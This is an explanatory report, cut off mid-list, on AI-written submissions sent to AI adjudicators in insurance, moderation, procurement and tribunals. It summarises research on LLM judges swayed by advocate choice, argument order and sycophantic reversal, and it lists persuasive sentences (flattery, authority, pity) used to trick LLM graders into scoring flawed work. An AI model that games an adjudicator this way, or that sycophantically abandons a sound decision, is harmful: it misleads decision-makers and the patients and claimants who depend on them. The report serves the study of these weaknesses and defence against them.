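# Procedural safeguards when AI systems decide on AI-written claims and briefs

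## How AI-written submissions reach AI decision systems

Insurers, online platforms, public buyers and tribunals all make decisions based on written requests. A patient asks an insurer to pay for a scan, a user asks a platform to restore a deleted post, a builder bids for a school contract, and a disabled person appeals against the refusal of a benefit. Each of these requests is a submission, meaning any text filed to obtain a decision. The filer is the person or organisation on whose behalf the text is filed, whoever or whatever wrote it.

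Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and assess documents, increasingly write the submissions in these cases. The bodies that receive submissions have also been buying AI. Some use it only to sort incoming submissions, while others have an AI adjudicator, a system that recommends or makes the decision. When one AI system writes a submission to win and another reads it, the outcome may depend less on the merits, the facts and rules that ought to settle the case. Courts and agencies have long had procedural rules to prevent this, such as page limits and a right of reply, but they wrote them for human advocates and human readers. Whether the rules still work depends a good deal on where in the process the AI is used.

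### From draft to appeal

Before many treatments, American health insurers check whether the plan covers the service, a step called prior authorization. Claims review usually comes after the care and determines whether the insurer pays and how much. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a US health policy research group, treats the two as separate steps with similar decision-making and rights of appeal.

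When a doctor's office sends an insurer a request for a scan, the insurer has no direct access to the patient's medical record and relies on a summary, which non-clinical staff often prepare (Stanford Health Policy, *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, 2026). AI tools now help those staff by pulling data from the record, explaining why the treatment is medically necessary, attaching supporting documents and checking that nothing is missing (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, 2026, a summary of the Stanford team's January 2026 article in *Health Affairs*). KFF also describes "ambient scribes", programs that automatically write up a patient's visit in the record, so the evidence behind a request can itself be partly machine-written.

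At intake, the insurer's system registers the request. Humphreys (2025) reports in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memorandum from a group of state insurance regulators, that insurers use AI at this stage to enter data, check whether medical records are complete, and extract facts from scanned documents. If the software misses a line in a scanned letter, people who handle the request later may never see it.

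The next step is triage, which sorts submissions by urgency, type or likely outcome. Then a person or a machine compares the request with the coverage rules and decides. The insurer sends a notice with the result and the reasons for it, and an LLM may write this notice too. Mello and colleagues think this could help, because many patients cannot understand the letters they get now, which is part of why so few appeal.

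An appeal is a new submission, so it starts the sequence again. Hospitals can use software to predict which refusals are most likely to be overturned on appeal and to draft the letters. Patients can also buy AI help with appeals. In *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, told Rogin, Mufson and Immell that the patient supplies the documents and pays roughly $40 or $50, and the AI writes the appeal. *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, from PYMNTS, reports that one such company, Claimable, uses an LLM trained on insurance law, legal precedents and medical literature, and sends the finished letter to the insurer for the patient. If the insurer refuses again, people with private coverage can ask for external review by a body independent of the plan.

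Tools that predict which appeals will succeed learn from the insurer's past decisions. If an insurer keeps refusing a certain kind of request, the tool predicts that appeals of that kind will fail and advises against filing them, so the refusals stand, even if whoever built the tool had no bad intent. Mello and colleagues call this a perverse incentive for insurers to keep denying requests.

The other settings have the same stages, but the importance of each stage varies. In a tender, the buyer publishes its criteria before anyone drafts a bid. A platform may complete all the stages in minutes. Judicial review, in which an English court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, also requires a judge's permission before the claim can go to a full hearing.

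### Sorting, recommending and deciding

An AI system can sort cases, which affects who reads them and when; recommend an answer, which a human then signs or doesn't; or decide a case with no human involved. US state regulators used a similar division when they surveyed health insurers. Insurers had to report what share of their algorithms run with no human intervention, what share suggest an answer to a human, and what share only supply information. The answers appear in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the state regulators work together.

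Of the 84 insurers that answered, 54 put the fully automated share at zero, another 27 at 5% or less, and three at a higher figure.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because the question counted algorithms rather than decisions. One respondent raised roughly this objection, asking, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" A single program that approves routine requests could settle most of an insurer's cases even if it were only one of twenty algorithms the insurer used. This is plausible because most requests succeed. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within the US public scheme for older people, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy.

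The categories also overlap in practice. One insurer told NAIC about a model meant either to approve a request automatically or to pass it to ordinary human review, and never to deny. That model decides the requests it approves and only sorts the rest. A filer has good reason to write for such a model, because its least favorable outcome is ordinary human review.

Sorting appeals by priority can also effectively decide a case if the delay is long enough. A patient who needs a scan this month gains little from an appeal that a program has marked as unlikely to succeed and delayed until spring. A tool that only supplies information may also influence the decision. Mello and colleagues worry that when AI assembles the file and writes the summary, the medical reviewer starts with a preconceived idea of the right answer. An insurer's survey form would count this use as support, though it may affect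 the reviewer much as a recommendation would.

### Four settings compared

An AI decision system can refuse a justified submission (a wrongful denial) or accept an unjustified one (a wrongful grant). Both errors matter in every setting, but the settings differ in who is harmed by each and in whether anyone is present to argue the other side.

| Setting | Opponent | How cases are judged | Who pays for a wrongful denial | Who pays for a wrongful grant | Decision-maker's stake |
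|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance appeal | None | Singly | The patient | The insurer, later its premium payers | Direct: it pays for what it grants |
| Content appeal | Usually none | Singly, in large numbers | The user who posted | Readers, and anyone the post targets | Indirect: review costs, advertisers, legal risk |
| Procurement | Rival bidders | Ranked against each other | The better bidder and the buyer | The buyer and the people it serves | Wants a good supplier; an official may have a favourite |
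| Administrative review | The public body | Singly | The claimant | Public funds, sometimes third parties | None for an independent tribunal; direct for an agency reviewing itself |

In an insurance appeal, nobody files a brief against the patient, but the insurer reading the patient's brief has a financial stake in the decision. Oliva argues in her interview with Rogin and colleagues that insurers profit from denials, so their adoption of tools that make denial easier deserves suspicion. Mello and colleagues think insurers have incentives both to approve and to deny. Automatic approval saves staff time, but cheap review also makes it cheaper to refuse or delay. These views seem compatible, since an insurer may well automate the easy approvals and still lean towards refusal in expensive cases.

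Content appeals are short. A user may have a few lines to explain why a post was satire, and there may be no document to check the explanation against. The person the post attacked usually takes no part in the appeal.

Procurement bids are ranked against each other, so an AI adjudicator that overrates every polished bid by the same amount still picks the right firm if all the bids are equally polished. If some bids are more polished than others, even a small advantage can swap first and second place, resulting in a wrongful grant to one firm and a wrongful denial to another. In an insurance appeal, each case has to meet a fixed standard, so the same bias produces a wrongful grant whenever it lifts a weak case above that standard.

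Administrative review applies public law, and the question is often narrower than a claimant expects. In judicial review, a judge decides whether the public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose well. A benefit tribunal can go further and replace the original decision. In both, the public body can answer the claimant's arguments. Employment tribunals are a related case, and they supply some of the best current figures on AI-assisted filing. There, a worker brings a claim against an employer, the employer replies, and a judge with no stake in the outcome decides under employment law.

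### Who is using AI now

There is solid evidence that AI is used on both sides of health insurance claims. KFF wrote in May 2026 that patients, providers and insurers had all adopted AI in claims review. The Stanford team reviewed AI vendors' online offerings and found a busy market, with most products aimed at either insurers or providers and a few sold to both. The team also drew on its own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford Health Care, a multi-hospital system. It cautions that concrete evidence on how widely the tools are used, and how well they work, "remains scarce".

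The commissioners' survey has the firmest numbers on the insurers' side. Sixteen states required answers from 93 insurers by January 2025, and 78 of them (84%) said they used AI. That figure covers marketing and fraud detection as well as coverage decisions, and Humphreys points out that the survey counted generalized linear models by design, though these statistical methods are much older than LLMs. Some insurers answered the open questions in identical words, which suggests that sister companies shared a script and that 93 overstates the number of independent choices.

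In early 2025, 52 of the 76 insurers selling individual medical plans said they were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. Only nine said the same about reviewing requests for denial, and four of those had it in production. The insurers were reporting on themselves to their own regulators, though the states had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance. The figures are also nearly two years old, and several states now require a clinician to make any medical denial.

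Patients could file many more appeals than they do now. Rogin and colleagues report that in 2023 insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where Americans buy individual coverage, issued about 73 million denials for in-network care, and patients appealed fewer than 1% of them. At that volume, each extra percentage point would mean about 730,000 more appeals a year. Outside health insurance, Barry (2026), claims director of a UK firm that handles professional indemnity claims, says in *How the rise in AI claimants could change PI* that AI lets claimants make increasingly sophisticated pseudo-legal demands.

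Government decision-makers also use AI. In WISeR, a US federal pilot in six states, contracted AI companies help administer prior authorization for certain services in traditional Medicare. Bair, in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, regards the pilot as a precedent that private insurers and state programmes are likely to follow, because it is easier to spread administrative software than to expand a clinical workforce.

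In the British employment tribunals, the evidence covers only the people who file claims, and human judges decide them. Single claims, which one worker brings alone, rose 39% to 50,000 in the year to March 2026, while claims brought by groups of workers fell 40%, according to the June issue of *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The September issue of *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the tribunals received 14,000 single claims from April to June, 28% more than in the same quarter a year earlier. They disposed of 6,100 and had 70,000 open. At that pace, they would need almost three years to close the open claims, even with no new filings.

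Official statistics do not measure why Employment Tribunal claims rose by 39%, though the headline of Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* attributes the rise to AI. In minutes that the article quotes, the tribunals' two presidents, Barry Clarke and Susan Walker, said AI was likely behind more complex claims and inflated schedules of loss (the claimant's sum of what the employer owes). They also reported that requests for interim relief, an order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the hearing, had gone from about 20 a year to a similar number each month at most offices. Clarke called the judges' view of AI's role in the complexity of claims anecdotal and saw no obvious explanation for the rise in claims, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). An employment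 lawyer whom Scottish Legal News interviewed blamed the delays mainly on years of underfunding. One in three UK employers with a growing number of workplace disputes called AI-written complaints a significant cause, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*. AI probably accounts for some of the length and complexity of claims, but its share of the 39% rise is unknown.

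Filings are also rising in administrative review, and again the cause has not been established. Benefit appeals rose from 30,000 in April to June 2025 to 46,000 in the same months of 2026, but the statisticians say it is too early to know whether the trend will last. The Administrative Court in London received 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. The judge in charge of the court told a users' meeting in June that he suspects people without lawyers are now filing with AI's help. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) leave the cause open. They say an AI effect here would be striking, because one would expect it to appear first in complaint schemes that cost little or nothing to enter. A surge in filings that AI makes possible and that strains the service receiving them is called agentic flooding.

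These numbers don't carry over to content appeals or procurement, where humans and AI could divide both the writing and the deciding quite differently. The commissioners' survey contains one item on purchasing, from an insurer that lists "AI review of third party responses and documentation" among its checks on suppliers. The phrase could mean review by an AI or review of the supplier's own AI.

### An invented insurer

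In an invented example, an insurer receives 1,000 AI-written appeals a week over refused scans. Of these, 400 are justified, but its staff can read only 150 appeals a week.

If the staff pick their 150 appeals at random and judge every one correctly, they grant about 60 scans. About 340 of the 850 unread appeals also deserve to succeed, so refusing all the unread appeals would produce about 340 wrongful denials a week, and granting them all would produce about 510 wrongful grants. Letting them wait would leave sick people in a backlog of more than 5,000 appeals after six weeks.

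An AI adjudicator that correctly decides nine in ten of both the justified and the unjustified appeals would make 34 wrongful denials and 51 wrongful grants among the 850. That is far better than every alternative, and it is the argument for using such a system.

But the adjudicator's rate of rejecting nine in ten unjustified appeals was measured on a particular set of letters. If appeal-writing services improved and three in ten unjustified appeals got through instead of one, wrongful grants would rise from 51 to 153 a week, and the insurer would pay for all of them. Its cheapest response would be to make the adjudicator stricter on all appeals, which would raise the number of patients wrongly denied justified scans above 34.

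## The difference between persuasion and manipulation

The hypothetical insurer's AI adjudicator made more mistakes once the appeal letters improved. An adjudicator that no letter could sway would avoid this problem, but it would make appeals pointless. A fair adjudicator has to respond to arguments, but it is hard to say which responses are legitimate.

### The duty to hear both sides

Courts and public bodies have a duty to hear each party before they decide, known as *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Each party must have the chance to put its own case and to answer the case against it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) gives two reasons for the duty. Modern lawyers mostly see it as a matter of fairness to the party. The older, classical reason is that a judge who has heard both sides is more likely to get the answer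 right. For either reason, a judge who lets a party speak but has already made up her mind has not given a fair hearing.

A judge also has to reach her own decision. Opposing parties rarely have equally good lawyers, and if the better lawyer always won, the facts and the law would hardly matter. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to avoid both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". Nobody has quantified how open to persuasion a judge should be. Suttle and Lillis think the limit is ultimately a political choice that depends partly on how a justice system wants to treat people who argue badly.

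### A definition and three test cases

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which describe manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, tricking the target, or pressuring the target. Each has counterexamples. Many people would call it manipulation when a teenager nags for a phone, even though the teenager tricks nobody. Dressing up for an interview is a non-rational influence, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

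AI researchers mostly use a version of the first account. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts rational persuasion with influence that works without the target's full awareness, and acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice.

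These definitions concern AI systems that influence people, and they fit badly when the reader is an LLM, because they depend on what the writer intended and what happened in the reader's mind. A patient who pays $40 for an AI-written appeal may only want to get a scan, and may not know which phrase in the letter worked. There is also no agreed test for whether an argument has bypassed an LLM's reasoning. The reasons an LLM writes for its decision are an imperfect guide, since Suttle and Lillis occasionally saw a model argue for one party and then name the other as the winner.

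A definition based on outcomes is easier to use. Under it, a submission manipulates an AI adjudicator when its wording, length, order or style changes the decision while the facts and legal grounds stay the same. Anyone with access to the adjudicator can look for such a change, called a presentation effect, with a paired test, which runs two versions of a case that differ only in presentation. The definition's drawback is that it leaves out blame, so an honest filer can manipulate a decision without knowing it. For procedural rules, though, this is probably an advantage, because a rule that required proof of intent would rarely apply to machine-written text.

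Three versions of an appeal over a refused scan show how far the definition reaches.

In one version, the patient's letter points out that the plan covers the scan after six weeks of failed physiotherapy, a clause the insurer had overlooked. The decision changes because the adjudicator now has a legal ground it lacked. This is persuasion, whether a person or a machine found the clause. Some evidence suggests that human courts also respond to this kind of content. Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, analysed the briefs in 444 US employment cases in which a party had asked the judge to rule without a trial. Citations to earlier cases predicted the winner better than any feature of style. Sentence length did not predict the outcome, while words like "clearly", which writing teachers discourage, went with slightly better results. These are correlations, and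 a party with a strong case has more good precedents to cite.

If two letters cite the same clause and the same medical facts but only the better-written one succeeds, that is a presentation effect. The successful letter may still have got the right result, because the adjudicator may have missed the clause in the other letter if it was buried in the fourth paragraph. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that clearer writing by the plaintiff can make the claims and requested remedies more explicit to an LLM judge. When a case has a right answer, a presentation effect proves that one of the two decisions was wrong, but the merits have to show which one. Marking down polished letters would therefore be a poor remedy, because the mistake may lie in how the adjudicator reads unpolished ones.

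Polish may once have been a fair thing to notice. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that relying on a shortcut can be rational as long as it correlates with what one wants to know. When a careful letter took hours to write, it may have been weak evidence that the writer had a serious case, but a careful letter that takes a minute is much weaker evidence.

The last version is the most difficult. Every sentence in the letter is true, but it leaves out that a similar scan a month ago found nothing. This omission changes the facts the adjudicator has rather than their presentation, and it may mislead more than any amount of polish would. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls a closely related tactic rational manipulation. The persuader sincerely believes the conclusion and gives good arguments for it, but deliberately withholds a true fact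 for fear that it would lead the other person astray. Under Breakey's definition, the other person must also have no compelling reason to expect this, which excludes open advocacy in court, where everyone knows that each lawyer presents one side.

American legal ethics makes a similar distinction. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Candor toward the tribunal* ordinarily allows a lawyer to present only the client's side, but she must not knowingly state falsehoods and must disclose directly adverse law that the opponent has missed. When the judge hears only one party, the lawyer must disclose every material fact she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, including damaging ones. The official comment explains that no opponent is there to present the other side.

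An insurance appeal looks much more like the one-party hearing than like a trial. But the rule binds lawyers before a tribunal, and most patients and letter-writing services are not lawyers. The insurer may have some of the missing facts in its own files, but that helps only if its adjudicator checks them. If AI drafting software leaves out the earlier scan and the patient never notices, nobody has deliberately suppressed it, so Breakey's definition doesn't apply, but the adjudicator still lacks that fact. Omissions need their own remedy, such as a duty to disclose or a check against the medical record, because a paired test will not find them.

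### Measuring persuadability

Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, studied how much an LLM's legal decisions depend on who argues the case. They needed hard questions because a competent adjudicator should answer an easy one the same way whoever is arguing. They chose 15 appeal decisions with at least one dissenting judge, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. An LLM condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

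Suttle and Lillis used four LLMs as advocates, chosen to differ in skill: GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. They told each model to write the strongest honest argument it could for one side, in at most 300 words. For each side of each case, each advocate wrote five arguments from the facts alone and five more after also reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. This produced 300 arguments per advocate and 1,200 in total.

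The judges were 20 LLM set-ups that varied in model size and in how much step-by-step reasoning they did before answering. In each trial, the judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by two different advocates, and then named the winner. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials and threw out 35 in which a small model gave no clear answer. They assigned the advocates to the parties at random, so each advocate argued the stronger and the weaker side about equally often, and having better cases could not explain why an advocate kept winning.

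They define pairwise persuadability, p₂, for one judge and two advocates. If the advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, then

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Suppose two advocates face each other 100 times and one wins 75 to 25. The judge's persuadability score for that pair is the difference in wins, 50, divided by twice the number of trials, 200, which gives 0.25. The score is 0 if each advocate wins 50 times and 0.5 if one wins every time. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate, here 75%. To calculate a judge's average persuadability, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences for all six possible pairs of advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials.

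Average persuadability ran from 0.08 to about 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. In the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won about 63% of trials before one judge and just over 90% before another. Because the formula counts a gap in either direction, a judge that decided at random would still average roughly 0.04 with about 100 trials per pair. The lowest scores are therefore weaker evidence of persuadability than they look, though Suttle and Lillis found a statistically significant effect for all 20 judges.

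GPT-5.1 sometimes judged its own arguments, and LLMs can favour text they wrote themselves. This bias can't explain most of the result, since judges from other companies also preferred GPT-5.1's arguments.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A judge can get a low score because it forms its own view of the case and keeps to it whoever argues, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and chooses more or less at random. In either case, each advocate would win about half the time.

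To separate them, Suttle and Lillis ran one-sided trials. They first had each judge decide a case from the facts and the legal question, with no arguments. Then they gave the judge an argument for the opposite result, written by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate. A judge with a view should usually keep it, while a judge without one should tend to follow whatever it just read. In half of these trials, the judge saw the case afresh, with the opposing argument added. In the other half, the argument came as a reply in a conversation that also contained the judge's first answer.

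The table gives the results for six of the judges. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most unequal pair | Changed its answer, case given afresh | Changed its answer, first answer in view | Result reversed when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
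| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| Mistral Small | 72% | 75% | 90% | 35% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 76% | 59% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 82% | 77% | 58% |

*The last three columns are for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first column uses arguments that the advocates wrote from the facts alone. Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude ran at the higher of two reasoning settings, GPT-5 nano at its lowest.*

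GPT-5.1 and Mistral Small, a smaller model from the French company Mistral, look equally hard to sway when they hear both sides. With only one side present, GPT-5.1 changed its answer in 17% of the fresh cases and Mistral Small in 75%. GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, looked the most independent when it heard two advocates, but gave way to a single advocate in 82% of cases. Its low persuadability score with two advocates almost certainly comes from failing to compare their arguments. A buyer who chose an adjudicator by that score alone would have picked one of the worst.

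These were hard cases, and a good argument with no reply might reasonably change a careful judge's mind now and then. But a judge that changes its mind three times out of four after hearing one side is difficult to defend.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a different weakness. It changed its answer in 11% of the fresh cases but in 55% of the conversations that contained its first answer. A smaller Claude model, Haiku 4.5, went from 29% to 88% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. People, by contrast, tend to stick to a position once they have stated it. Suttle and Lillis attribute the result to sycophancy, LLMs' tendency to agree with the user, which training for helpfulness can encourage. In a dispute between two parties, there is no single user to agree with.

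This matters for insurance, where an appeal normally follows a refusal and nobody argues the other side. If an insurer's system presents the appeal letter as a reply to its own earlier refusal, some models may reverse the refusal far too easily, and the insurer will grant claims it should have refused. Giving the case to the model afresh would have helped with Claude, but it made things slightly worse with GPT-5.1, so an insurer would have to test the model it uses.

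### Swapping the order of the parties

The clearest presentation effect in the study came from changing only the order of the parties and their arguments. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with that order reversed, and between 11% and 58% of results changed, depending on the judge. They chose this pair because it was the most unequal. If order matters even when one argument is usually much stronger, it should matter at least as much when the two are close.

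Three of the 20 judges consistently leaned towards the party they read first, and five towards the party they read second. The other 12 judges' changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so they would not show up in how often the first party wins.

Some reversals would have happened even if the order had stayed the same, because an LLM can answer the same question differently on two runs. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having each judge decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs can disagree in up to 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so its 11% of reversals may be only ordinary inconsistency. There is much stronger evidence of an order effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time. That allows for about 6% disagreement between runs, but 18% of its results changed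 with the order.

The order of evidence can influence human judges as well as AI models. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases from an earlier experiment, in which judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people rated the defendant's guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last. GPT-4o's ratings also clearly depended on the order, and the newer GPT-5.2 showed a similar but weaker effect.

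### Content or form

The persuadability score shows how much the advocate matters, but not why. An advocate can win by finding a sound point that its rival missed, which is legitimate, or by putting the same points more fluently, which is a presentation effect. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to distinguish the two.

The first analysis compared the two sets of arguments. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, then giving every advocate the real lawyers' arguments should narrow the gap between them. The average score fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant for any judge.

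Next they had two copies of the same model argue against each other and gave only one copy the real arguments. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 this way, each before four judges. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight contests, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of these results was statistically significant on its own, but eight out of eight is unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o gained more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if the weaker advocate had been missing more points.

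They also compared countries. LLMs probably know more American law than Irish law, so an LLM judge that responds to legal substance should distinguish good arguments from bad more easily in the American cases. Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the difference was significant in only 13. With five cases from each country, the particular cases could easily account for some of the difference.

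Content plays some part, but Suttle and Lillis say they can't measure how much. Supplying the real arguments had only a small effect, which suggests that missing points explain only a modest share of the gap between strong and weak advocates. The rest may not all be style, because an advocate with 300 words has to choose which points to make, and a good choice is part of the content. GPT-5.1 built its case on the wording of the law more often than the other advocates did, and arguments of that kind did better overall. This is hard to interpret, because an advocate may fall back on a law's general purpose when the wording doesn't support the advocate's side.

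Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the argument in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and about 90 would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest. The LLM judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The LLM judges may have been responding to something the graduates didn't value, but the graduates agreed too little with each other to be a reliable standard.

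The number of separate points an advocate made had a small and mixed effect on who won. For 15 of the 20 judges, the advocate that made more points won more often. The effect was significant for eight judges, of whom five favoured the advocate with more points and three favoured the one with fewer. The strongest preference for more points gave that advocate only 59% of the wins. Counting points is also unreliable. Two research assistants agreed on the count in only one of 50 arguments, and an LLM did the counting for the full set.

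### Limits of the evidence

Suttle and Lillis chose cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer to check the decisions against. Their results can't show whether good advocacy led the LLMs to better or worse decisions. Most insurance appeals and benefit claims are probably easier than a split appeal ruling, and an AI adjudicator may be harder to sway when the rules clearly favour one side. But both advocates in the experiment had the same fixed set of facts, while a real filer can also choose which facts to mention.

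The score also uses the advocate's identity as a stand-in for the quality of its arguments, so it depends on which advocates are tested. Four advocates of nearly equal skill would make every judge look hard to persuade, and adding a much weaker one would make the same judges look easily swayed. The published scores are useful for comparing judges with one another, but they don't measure how often a real claimant would win by buying better software.

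It is also unclear whether human judges would do better. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, says that finding out would require experiments on judges. Skilled advocates do help their clients in human courts. Nelson and Epstein found that lawyers with experience before the US Supreme Court were more likely to win there than first-timers. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied minor criminal charges in a Texas county that assigns lawyers to poor defendants almost at random. Replacing a lawyer at the 10th percentile of effectiveness with one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points, in a sample where 53% of charges were dismissed.

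That gap is much smaller than those between the advocates Suttle and Lillis studied, but the two are hard to compare. Skill seems to have helped the Texas lawyers partly in their dealings with prosecutors, and many of their cases were presumably clear-cut. Mikdash and colleagues found that the lawyer mattered most where the law was ambiguous, and the split appeal rulings all involved ambiguous law.

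The AI judges in the study are already dated. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis finished their follow-up trials, so some of their results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have released stronger models since. Bessis and colleagues found a weaker order effect in GPT-5.2, which gives some reason to expect newer models to be steadier. But Suttle and Lillis's results don't show a simple improvement with size or more reasoning, so an agency or insurer that upgrades its AI adjudicator would need to run the tests again.

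## What sways an AI adjudicator besides the merits

Suttle and Lillis found that the choice of advocate and the order of the arguments can change an LLM's decision in hard legal cases. Most research on other influences covers bank complaints, mathematics marking and recruitment rather than legal cases. The effects vary widely in size, and some of the best-known ones shrink when researchers measure them more carefully.

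### Better writing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, takes complaints about banks and other financial firms and publishes many of them with the firms' responses. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. Their AI detector flagged almost none before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 9.8% by March 2024. After the release, firms gave some form of relief in 49.3% of the probably AI-written complaints and 39.9% of the probably human-written ones.

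People who use LLMs may differ from people who don't, so this gap alone proves little. To isolate the effect of the LLM, Shin and colleagues used two features of the complainant's neighbourhood that affect who uses one: how many households have internet access, and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. If these features influence a firm's answer only through LLM use, then using an LLM raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). That assumption looks reasonable, since neither feature predicted relief before ChatGPT existed.

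Shin and colleagues tested whether an LLM can help a complaint by improving the prose without adding facts. Across three experiments, 1,010 people read complaints with the same facts, some edited by ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Editing raised the ratings by about 0.3 points in two experiments, one of which recruited people with experience in finance. In the third, the edited and original complaints were the same length, and the gain was only 0.17 points. Length may explain part of the benefit, though the third experiment also used different complaints.

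Financial firms decided the real complaints and people rated the experimental ones, so none of this is evidence about AI adjudicators. It is useful as a baseline, because it suggests that the human reviewers an insurer might replace with an LLM are already swayed by more than the merits.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, gave complaints from the same database to AI adjudicators. Two LLMs, instructed to keep every fact, each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that varied with the supposed writer's age, education, social status and home area. Three AI adjudicators then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. The adjudicators were the LLMs GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each remedy instead of text.

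On average, style made very little difference. Complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated and better-off writers did slightly better, but no two groups' rates of monetary awards differed by more than half a percentage point. Facts mattered far more. When Priest compared a version of each complaint that documented a bank error with one that made the problem the customer's own fault, the difference in outcomes was 49 to 387 times the largest gap between styles.

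Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. These rates look worse for an individual complainant because the systems rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it for 8.6% of the texts, and its decisions differed in 3.8% of pairs. In half of those, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version won and the second lost. So when one version of a complaint won money, another version had about a 22% chance of losing (1.9 / 8.6). The same calculation gives about 28% for GPT-5-mini.

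Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with style. When Priest ran the same texts again, GPT-4o-mini chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them. Some rewrites also changed a fact that could matter. One AI checker flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for this, and another flagged 11.7%. But in the 40 complaints that the checkers examined in full, leaving out the flagged rewrites hardly reduced the disagreement.

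The choice between two LLMs to rewrite a complaint accounted for 47% of the variation in how Jev, an AI adjudicator, judged different versions of it. The supposed writer's background accounted for less than 2%, counting only effects that appeared in both LLMs' rewrites. At least with Jev, a complainant's choice of writing software may matter more than whether the letter sounds educated.

### Rhetorical appeals

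In mathematics, only the working ought to count, so any effect of rhetoric is plainly a mistake. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to problems from six test sets, and people checked them. Fourteen LLM judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. There were seven kinds of sentence:

- **Majority:** most people agree with this solution.
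- **Consistency:** the judge has approved similar work before.
- **Flattery:** the judge is an expert who will see the point.
- **Reciprocity:** the writer made an effort and trusts the judge to recognise it.
- **Pity:** the writer worked under difficult circumstances.
- **Authority:** an expert has checked the solution.
- **Identity:** a judge that values logic will naturally agree.

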